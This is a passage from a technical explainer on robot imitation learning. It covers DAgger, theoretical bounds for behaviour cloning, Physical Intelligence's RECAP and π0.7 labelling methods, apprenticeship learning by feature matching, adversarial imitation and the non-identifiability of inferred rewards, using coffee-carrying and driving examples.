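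DAgger is demanding for the demonstrator. Twenty rounds of the kart game require about 20,000 steering decisions, which takes a little over an hour at five a second. In the simplest version, the policy controls the kart after the first round, and her steering is only recorded as data. With a robot arm, she would have to say what movement she would make from a position she would never have got into, without seeing or feeling the effect. The robot also has to be allowed to make mistakes, even when the task involves real coffee.

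Robotics teams often use a more practical version in which the person watches the robot and takes control when she thinks it necessary. She can then feel how the robot responds to her actions again, but the data include corrections only for the mistakes she notices and minds. An operator who sees nothing wrong with carrying coffee over a laptop will not intervene when the robot does it.

### When cloning avoids the growth

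For more than a decade, the squared bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can do much better under certain conditions. Let $J$ now stand for total reward, and let $R$ be the largest total reward an attempt can earn. If the algorithm minimises the logarithmic loss over a finite set of candidate policies $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

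$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The formula does not include the length of the task, $H$. With a thousand candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and 95% confidence, the robot loses at most about 8.5% of the maximum reward, $R$, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. The standard analysis of cloning had an extra factor of $H$. If the robot can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows with $H$, so the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

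The proof uses whole attempts instead of single steps. The learned policy and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever is in control. The learned policy can lose at most $R$ from a disagreement. Training with the logarithmic loss lowers the probability of disagreement as demonstrations accumulate. The older bound remains true, but it starts from the error rate per step and must allow for the worst possible arrangement of those errors.

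The result requires the candidate policies to include the expert's own. That is doubtful when the operator can see more than the robot's cameras show. It was doubtful for the kart too, whose policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and was unlikely to be able to reproduce a person's steering. The bound also stays independent of the task's length only if the policy uses the same parameters throughout, as nearly all modern systems do.

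The expert must also always act the same way in the same situation, which people don't do. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, under which halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations. If the task gives reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when the conditions hold, a method that consults the expert during training cannot improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies. Consulting her can still help when the policy cannot represent what she does, which may be why it helped so much with the kart. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these experiments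 do not test cloning on the less regular behaviour of people.

### Why continuous movement can make it worse

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on how often the policy and the expert choose different actions. When an action is a joint angle or a speed, a learned policy is almost always off by some tiny amount, so a guarantee based on counting mismatches is uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, but its chance of exactly matching the expert stays at zero.

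They then proved that tiny errors can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. They considered systems in which the effect of any push dies away quickly, as a marble settles after someone nudges the bowl, and in which it also dies away when the expert is in control. For some families of such problems, any smooth policy that chooses its action from the current situation alone, with at most some fixed random noise added, has a worst-case error in use of at least a constant times

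$$\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; c\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's own situations with $n$ demonstrations, and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy's actions may change from one situation to the next. The factor $1.05^{H}$ is about 11 over 50 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps, which take four seconds at 50 movements a second. The ceiling may stop the growth long before that.

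The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands. Each has an expert policy that keeps it steady but makes the other system swing further and further. There are too few demonstrations for the robot to tell which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both cases, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any policy the robot picks to imitate the expert makes one of the two systems unstable, so small errors grow.

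The proof concerns what demonstrations alone can reveal, so it applies to any algorithm that returns such a policy without trying anything out, including inverse reinforcement learning. If the system itself is unstable, so that small disturbances grow on their own, exponential growth is possible with any type of policy. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth.

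One way to avoid even the worst case is action chunking, in which the robot commits to several movements before looking again. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning with squared error did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. But random movements and no movement both produced smaller errors than any learned policy, because the system settled down by itself when it wasn't deliberately steered.

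Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path and her actions keep the system stable. This is a reason to record an operator who wobbles and recovers rather than one who repeats the same clean movement thousands of times, because the policy will need examples of recovering from errors.

### Scoring practice: RECAP

Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that builds vision-language-action models, uses action chunking in its robots. Its model π0.7 predicts 50 movements at a time, usually a second's worth, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before using a new prediction. Plain behavioural cloning treats every recorded action as equally worth copying. The company's recent models also use judgements about which actions were good.

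*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's RECAP method, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It begins with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the company adds demonstrations and then lets the robot practise. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct the robot.

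A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. Its training uses a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The method then scores an action by its advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

$V(s)$ is the predicted total of the remaining rewards, and $N$ is the number of steps over which the advantage is measured. Suppose the prediction is −300, meaning 300 steps to go. If the prediction is −220 fifty steps later, the advantage is $-50 - 220 + 300 = 30$, because the robot has saved 30 steps. If the robot fumbles and the new prediction is −290, the advantage is −40.

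RECAP turns this number into a text label that accompanies the action in training: "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to predict the actions under both labels and receives the positive one when deployed. The robot still copies actions, but now those that people and earlier versions of the policy took when things went better than expected.

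The data-selection example from the coffee task, with fifteen operators who went over the laptop and five who took the detour, shows what this can do to a preference. Suppose the value function labels 80% of the direct moves positive, because they are quicker, and only 20% of the detour moves. Among the positive moves, the share of detours is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.2 + 15 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{13},$$

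or about 8%, down from 25% in the recordings. If the person who scores the attempts counts a trip over the laptop as a failure, the percentages might be reversed, and the detour's share would rise to 57%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the definition of success.

In the company's trials, people wrote this definition separately for each task. In one task, the robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt and put it on a stack at the table's top right corner. One version also required the collar to face up, to test whether practice could remove the specific fault of folding the shirt with the collar face down. People can therefore use RECAP to teach a preference about how a task is done if they anticipate it and write it into the definition.

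RECAP uses operators' corrections more directly, labeling every corrective action positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They don't rely on corrections alone, because taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and operators are inconsistent and cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. RECAP uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself.

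According to the company's report, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. The company designed, ran and scored these trials itself, so the size of the improvement still needs independent confirmation.

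### Labelling quality and asking for the best: π0.7

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that learns from the specialists' practice as well as from demonstrations, failed attempts and video of people. Cloning this mixture without labels would teach the robot to blend good attempts with bad ones, so each attempt in the training data is labeled with how it went.

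The description includes the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label marking the stretches in which the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. In one sample prompt for peeling vegetables, the length is 8,000 steps, the quality is 5 and the mistake label is "false". During training, the algorithm randomly leaves out parts of the description so that the model can also work without them.

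When running the robot, the company always sets the quality label to 5 and the mistake label to "false". It sets the speed label to the 15th percentile of attempt lengths for the task, to direct the robot to finish faster than about 85% of the recorded attempts. The company can also strengthen the labels' effect by computing the model's movement with and without them, then shifting the movement further in the direction of the difference.

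The company's tests suggest that π0.7's performance depends heavily on the labels. On espresso making, box building and laundry folding, π0.7 roughly matched the RECAP specialists, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did. A version trained without the labels and another trained without the practice data both did worse on all of these tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* summarises another test, in which adding more data of lower average quality made the unlabelled model worse, while the labelled one kept improving.

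Labelling also gives annotators considerable influence. A single score has to cover accuracy, care, neatness and anything else the annotator notices, and the same scores are used for every owner of the robot. The speed setting may also work against caution. Carrying coffee the long way round the laptop takes more time, so a robot that aims for the fastest 15% of attempts will tend to learn from people who took the direct route. An annotator could offset this by giving the direct route a low score, but only if she thinks about the laptop while watching the recording.

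Physical Intelligence also ran the π0.7 tests itself, and outsiders have questioned its interpretation of at least one. The company presented loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new combination of familiar skills. The Decoder pointed out that the training data include video of a different robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, a task with a very similar structure. The company concedes that, with so much data, it is hard to say which tasks are really new to the model. Cowling's ball-and-basket study was an outside test, but of the company's older π0.5 model. More outside tests may follow, because Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces that outside developers can now train the company's latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots.

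### Carrying a named style to a new task

A quality score ranks one attempt above another, so it cannot represent a preference between equally good styles, such as a low grasp and a high one. When Hong and colleagues trained a policy with style labels and then adapted it to a new task using unlabeled demonstrations, it followed the requested style only slightly more often than chance. In October 2026 they proposed a remedy called Self-Labeled Preference Transfer, in which the model labels the new demonstrations itself.

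The model first learns from labelled demonstrations of several tasks. It learns to perform a task in a requested style and to answer questions about short clips, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. The researchers then freeze a copy of the question-answering part and use it to label demonstrations of a new task. Finally, they train the policy on these labelled demonstrations, so the user can request a style on the new task in the same words as before.

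In simulation, the method labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. The resulting policy followed the request in 83.8% of attempts, averaged over five kinds of style, compared with 59.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and both completed the task about equally often. On a real arm, it followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for ordinary fine-tuning. In one transfer on the real arm, the robot learned near and wide detours while carrying objects and then used them when pushing a bowl. In the other, it learned direct shots and shots off the cushion in air hockey and then used them in billiards.

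Hong and colleagues looked more closely at two simulated styles: where to place an object (centre or corner) and how high to grasp it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task and in which it followed the requested style. All five versions started from the same labelled training.

| Training on the new task | Placement: completed | Placement: style followed | Grasp height: completed | Grasp height: style followed |
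|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Demonstrations without labels | 69 | 52 | 95 | 50 |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 66 | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| Demonstrations with the model's own labels | 86 | 83 | 95 | 90 |
| Demonstrations with correct labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Before training on the new task, the policy responded well to requests for a style. It lost that ability when trained on unlabelled demonstrations, even though they contained both styles in equal numbers. Because no label marked which grasps were low and which were high, the policy learned to ignore the requested style. Shuffled labels did no better, so the benefit comes from labels that match the movements, not from the extra words in the prompt.

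The method can transfer only styles that already have names and appear in the new demonstrations. In these experiments, the labelling step was also limited to one of two answers for each style.

### Habits and reasons

Copying preserves details that are hard to write down, such as the firmness of a grip or the pace of a pour. It also preserves habits, such as the pause that froze some of Cowling's policies. This happens because the training objective gives the same credit for predicting both kinds of behavior.

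Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore what someone tells it to do there. In their data for clearing tables, rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes always go in a tub. In tests, π0.7 followed instructions to do the reverse considerably more often than the company's earlier models. This is an improvement in control, but the recordings still don't show why people normally sort things that way. Someone who knows that the tub goes to the dishwasher can work out that a paper plate belongs in the bin, even if she has never cleared one before, whereas a policy trained only on demonstrations with china plates may put the paper plate in the tub.

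The labels that these methods add do not explain why a person chose an action. "Advantage: positive" means that an attempt was going better than expected, a quality of 5 means that an annotator approved, and "wide detour" describes the shape of a path. DAgger collects a person's actions in more situations, but not her reasons for them. If an open sketchbook replaces the laptop, a person who was worried about spills will take the detour again, but if an old newspaper replaces it, she may carry the coffee straight across. Her earlier demonstrations show only that she steered around a flat object on the desk.

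## Matching an expert's trade-offs by apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm totals each feature of the expert's behaviour, such as time in the left lane or time in contact with another car, and searches for a policy with about the same totals. It does not predict the expert's action in each situation, so the robot may take different actions.

### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng call a policy's average totals its feature expectations:

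$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of all $k$ feature values at step $t$, so $\mu(\pi)$ is a list of $k$ average totals in which later steps count for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The algorithm estimates the person's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging these totals over her demonstrations.

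The designer needs features with values between 0 and 1, and a model of how actions change the situation that is good enough for a reinforcement learning program to find the best policy for any set of weights. The absolute values of the weights may add up to at most 1. This only fixes the scale, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The expert doesn't have to perform perfectly.

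### The search for weights

The algorithm builds up a collection of policies in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights on which the person beats every policy in the collection by the widest possible margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

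If the collection contains policies $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{i-1}$, the margin in step 2 is

$$t_i = \max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1}\;\min_{j<i}\; w\cdot\bigl(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_j)\bigr).$$

A support vector machine, a standard classification tool, does the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here one group contains only the person's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the robot's policies. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no specialised solver. It keeps a blend of the policies found so far and uses the person's feature expectations minus the blend's as the next weights.

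The coffee task shows how the search can go wrong and recover. Suppose the arm can take the direct route (length 1.0), the detour (1.5), or a long route around the edge of the desk (3.0). The features are the route's length and the number of times it passes over the laptop, both unscaled for simplicity. The person demonstrates the detour.

Suppose the search starts from the direct route. The detour is longer and avoids the laptop, so the weights that most favour it are +0.45 for length and −0.89 for the laptop. Under those weights, the person appears to enjoy long routes, and the best policy is the wander. The next weights must favour the detour over both the direct route and the wander, which gives −0.45 for length and −0.89 for the laptop. The best policy is now the detour, so the margin falls to zero and the search stops.

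The final weights give a pass over the laptop the same penalty as 2.0 units of length, though any penalty above that of 0.5 units would fit the demonstration equally well.

When the search stops, the collection contains at least one policy that performs at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the person, whatever her real weights are. Which policy that is depends on those weights, which nobody knows, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. A theorem in geometry limits the number the designer has to examine to $k+1$, or sixteen for the fifteen driving features. Alternatively, a program can calculate the blend of policies whose average feature expectations come closest to the person's. The robot then makes a weighted random choice among these policies at the start of each attempt and follows the chosen one to the end.

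### Why matching the totals is enough

Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$, which may be a blend, has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the person's. For any weights whose sizes add up to at most 1,

$$\bigl|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\bigr| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; 1\cdot\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert_2$, is never more than the sum of the weights' absolute values. The proof covers the person's real weights, so the robot performs within $\varepsilon$ of her by her own standard, even if the algorithm's final weights are very different from hers.

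The proof takes $\mu_E$ as known, but a few demonstrations give only an estimate. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result still holds if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The largest total reward possible is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)=0.1$ means a tolerance of a tenth of that maximum. With fifteen features and 95% confidence, the formula gives $3{,}000\times\ln 600$, or about 19,200 demonstrations. At two minutes each, they would take 640 hours to record. The driving test used one two-minute demonstration. With the same figures, the proof allows for about 11,000 rounds, but the driving test ran 30.

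These numbers are enough for any task that meets the assumptions, even a very difficult one, so an ordinary task may need far fewer. But they mean that the theorem doesn't guarantee the driving results, which are only experimental evidence. The theorem also assumes that the features can express the person's reward exactly. If they can only approximate it, the robot's possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation.

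### A grid with hidden rewards

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the robot in a random direction. The expert was a program that followed the best policy. The algorithm received the expert's trajectories but not the rewards, and its 64 features indicated which block the robot was in.

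The experiment compared the apprenticeship algorithm with three methods that copied the expert's actions. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned how often the expert moved in each direction within a block. One of them chose moves at random according to those frequencies, and the other always made the most common move. The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the method that copied individual squares needed far more. The two block-level methods never matched the expert's performance, because a single pattern of moves for a whole block is too crude to describe a good route.

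The test favoured the apprenticeship algorithm. Its features matched the hidden rewards exactly, and it had an exact model of how moves worked, which the copiers did not use. The copiers were also much simpler than today's neural-network policies. The experiment does show the value of a compact and correct list of features. When Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations.

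### Five ways to drive

For the highway test, one of the two authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic, so a driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The simulator recorded the situation ten times a second, giving 1,200 samples for each style. The table shows the share of time the car spent in collision with another, and the weight the algorithm gave to collisions when it produced the selected policy.

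| Style demonstrated | Person: time in collision | Robot: time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep to the right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Keep off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
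| Keep to the middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the robot reproduced the style in every case. They could not score the results against a true reward because there was none; the person had simply driven in the manner described.

In the first style, which they called "nice", the person spent 13.25% of the time in the left lane, 20.33% in the middle lane, 59.83% in the right lane and 6.58% off the road on the right. With the learned weights for these features, her score is

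$$0.1325(0.0077)+0.2033(0.0078)+0.5983(0.0318)-0.0658(0.0035)\approx 0.0214.$$

The robot spent 9.04%, 22.87%, 60.41% and 7.64% of its time in the same places. Its brief collisions and excursions off the left of the road barely lowered its score, which was also about 0.0214, even though it drove differently from the expert.

None of these six totals differs between the person and the robot by more than 0.042, so no admissible weights on them could make the two drives' scores differ by more than that, on a scale where the best possible moment scores 1. This is stronger evidence of a match than equal scores under the algorithm's own weights. The published figures leave out the other nine features, which describe the distance to the nearest car.

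The last two rows of the table suggest what an inferred reward can add to a record of behaviour. The person spent 6.0% of the time in collision in both styles, but she was aiming at the cars in one and ignoring them in the other. The learned weight on collisions is more than ten times larger in the first. Abbeel and Ng noted that the weights generally made sense, though their theory doesn't guarantee this.

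Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues later applied the approach to a real robotic car in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008). They inferred the trade-offs between the terms of a route planner's cost function from a few demonstrations, then used them to steer the car around a parking lot.

### Where the standard comes from

The algorithm succeeded as much with the robot that learned to hit cars as with the one that learned to avoid them, because it has no built-in rule that collisions are bad. It guarantees only that the robot will do about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, however dangerous that standard is. The guarantee also allows less obvious faults, such as following other cars too closely, if the demonstrator habitually does the same.

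The designer's choice of features limits what the robot can learn from a demonstration. For example, a robot using Abbeel and Ng's features could learn to leave room for a car in the next lane only if doing so affected those features.

In all the driving experiments, a person also chose the final policy by inspecting those the algorithm had found. This is a safeguard, since someone who sees a robot crashing into cars can reject its policy. But the person may miss some faults, and they judge by their own idea of good driving, which may not be the demonstrator's. The learned behaviour in the table therefore reflects this person's choice as well as the demonstration.

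### Is it imitation after all?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in his Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the algorithm imitates the expert directly and uses reinforcement learning only as a tool. On his reading, the weights in each round act as a classifier that distinguishes the human from every policy so far, and the robot then looks for a policy that the classifier will label as human. He concludes that the method will reproduce every quirk a weighted sum of features can detect and will never perform better than the expert.

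An unsteady demonstration illustrates both claims. Suppose the person takes the detour but wobbles, so her route has length 1.7 instead of the 1.5 of a clean detour. Starting from the direct route, the algorithm again finds the wander and then the clean detour. It now stops, because a blend of those two matches her average exactly. The blend takes the clean detour in 87% of attempts and the long wander, of length 3.0, in the other 13%. It reproduces the extra length from her wobble on average, but does so by sometimes taking a long wander that she never demonstrated.

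As Christiano says, the blend is no better than the expert. But the collection also contains the clean detour, which is better for anyone who dislikes long routes, and a designer who looked through the policies would probably choose it. This is why Abbeel and Ng describe the result as comparable to or better than the expert's performance. Christiano is right about the blend, which can exceed the expert by at most $\varepsilon$, while Abbeel and Ng are right that a single policy can exceed her by more, if somebody recognises that it does.

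Christiano's more serious objection concerns a robot that cannot do everything the human does. He imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the robot cannot learn to do. A star then reliably indicates that the human was playing, so the classifier may come to rely on it. A robot trained to get stars may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

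This doesn't contradict the 2004 theorem, which assumes that the expert's behaviour is among the policies available to the robot. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the demonstrations were recorded. An operator who steers the robot by remote control can show only movements the robot can make. Video of bare hands may include many movements it can't make, such as opening a jar with one hand.

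Christiano's remedy is for the human to find out which behavior distinguishes her from the robot and stop doing it. With a weighted sum, she might read the weights, see the large one on stars, and play again without collecting any. He had set out the general idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, for systems that are very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others. This remedy works well if collecting stars was incidental. If she collected them because she valued them, she has to leave that preference out of her demonstration so that the robot can learn her others.

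### Telling the robot which features are good

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), had similarly complained that the original guarantee ensures the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, but "also almost as badly". In their solution, the designer states in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad, without having to say how much it matters.

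They treat learning as a game. The robot picks a policy, or a blend $\psi$ of several, and an imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make the robot look worst in comparison with the expert. If every feature counts in favour, the weights are all zero or more and add up to 1, and the robot's best guaranteed advantage is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\; w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\bigr).$$

This number is never negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the result is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The robot can then reply with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy beats the expert's on every feature, $v^*$ is positive, and the robot can outperform her without knowing the weights.

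The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert, and repeats. At the end, the robot chooses at random among all the policies found. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows much more slowly with the number of features than Abbeel and Ng's. With fifteen features and the tolerance used above, both formulas give about 11,000 rounds. With a thousand features, Syed and Schapire's gives about 28,000 and Abbeel and Ng's about 1.15 million.

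Syed and Schapire compared the methods in a driving simulator with three features, which treated speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, having 1.1 a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method copied both the speed and the collisions, while the new method's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road as often as possible. The projection method matched the demonstrator's 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road a second. The new method's policy drove at medium speed, without colliding or leaving the road.

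The robot also drove at medium speed with no collisions when it had no demonstrator. Its speed and collision results were the same as after watching the bad driver, so its good behaviour came from the designer's signs. This is useful when the demonstrator is trying to hit other cars, but it is a drawback when the designer has misjudged what the demonstrator wants, because the method can treat an unusual preference as poor performance.

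The sign of many features is hard to specify. For example, a robot should come close to a person when bringing her coffee but keep its distance when carrying coffee past her. Syed and Schapire recommend that a designer who is unsure include both the feature and its negative. But doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

### The case for inferring goals

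Abbeel and Ng chose to learn a reward because reinforcement learning treats the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The coffee arm, for example, can use its estimate of how strongly to avoid the laptop to plan a new route after someone moves it.

Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example in which copying fails badly. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does. By several standard measures of similarity, the robot imitates her best by failing every time, because she never stacks slowly.

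Feature matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the features are whether the blocks end up stacked and how long the attempt took, as a fraction of ten seconds. Suppose also that a failure takes two seconds. The mix of slow successes and failures that comes closest to the person's averages on these features fails about 37% of the time, whereas she fails 5% of the time. A robot that maximised a reward with enough weight on a finished stack would stack the blocks slowly in every attempt, which is what she would want.

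The advantage of inferring a goal comes from pursuing it, so an algorithm that infers weights only to match the expert's totals gives up part of that advantage. But a robot that maximises the wrong reward can end up far from anything the person would do. A perfect copy avoids this danger, which Christiano calls the main safety attraction of copying, but he points out that this protection disappears when the robot can't copy exactly, as with the blocks. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximisation then, though he would still like to avoid some of its problems.

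In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Even if they are right, a robot trained this way could still fail at its task, for example by dropping the blocks.

### From hand-made features to a trained classifier

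A designer who fears that her list of features is too short could make a separate feature for every combination of situation and action. Abbeel and Ng noted that this would let the algorithm represent any reward. Their small grid, with four moves in each square, would need 65,536 features. With the same tolerance and confidence as before, their bound would rise to about 194 million demonstrations.

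Researchers therefore tried to have programs find the features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) built them automatically and compared its method with Abbeel and Ng's on a stretch of highway not used in training. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) dropped the list of features and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network.

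Their network is a classifier. It receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the robot and not from the expert. The robot's policy learns at the same time to make its behaviour hard to tell from the expert's. Apart from an optional term that encourages varied behaviour, the two networks compete over

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\ln D(s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

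In each round, the robot runs its current policy, the classifier gets slightly better at distinguishing the robot's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy shifts slightly towards behaviour that the classifier rates as more like the expert's. The classifier replaces the weights used in the 2004 method. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) describes it as a surrogate reward function. Christiano described the older method as a contest between a classifier and a policy, which is literally true of this one.

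Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. With a simulated four-legged "ant", versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and Schapire's method did worse than random movement. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the new method.

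With adversarial imitation, the robot needed about as much practice as it would have needed to learn the task from a known reward, which is practical in a simulator but much less so with a real arm handling coffee. Still, *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016, with later additions) reports an experiment in which real robots used adversarial imitation to learn from raw depth images how to move among people in a socially acceptable way. Ho and Ermon attributed cloning's need for so much data to compounding errors, but Foster and colleagues have since shown that cloning can avoid this compounding under some conditions.

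Removing the feature list also removes a way to see what the robot has learned. A designer can read a weight of −0.077 beside the word "collision", and Christiano's game player can read a large weight beside "star", but neither can read a neural network that way. The classifier may also pick up quirks that no designer would have listed. If an operator always waits nearly three seconds before she moves, as Cowling's did, the classifier can easily distinguish her behaviour from a policy that starts at once, so training will push the robot towards waiting.

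Even when training succeeds, it doesn't produce a description of the goal. Once the robot behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can do no better than output 50% for everything they both do, and a reward that is the same everywhere can't guide a robot at a new desk. The driving survey describes a later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to recover a reward that still works when the effects of the robot's actions change.

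## Inferring a goal when several fit the same behaviour

A robot needs a reward function to plan a route across a new desk, but many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coffee task. A person guides the robot's arm along a curved path, and the robot could conclude that it should stay close to her, keep away from a laptop, do both, or just move in curves. More recordings of the same path at the same desk would not show which goal is right, because they would fit all four.

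### Rewards that fit equally well

In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every route has the same score and anything the person does is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another unhelpful solution, which gives a positive reward to the recorded action in each situation and zero to every other action. It explains the demonstrations perfectly, but it only copies them and gives no guidance for situations the person was never in.

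Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms avoided such solutions with two rules of thumb. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. They also favoured small rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, tends to leave only a few situations with any reward. Both rules reflect the kind of explanation the designer prefers and add no evidence about the person.

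Other changes to a reward are harder to exclude because they never affect the best behaviour. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, as with Abbeel and Ng's weights. Another is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each situation and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Over a whole trajectory, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did.

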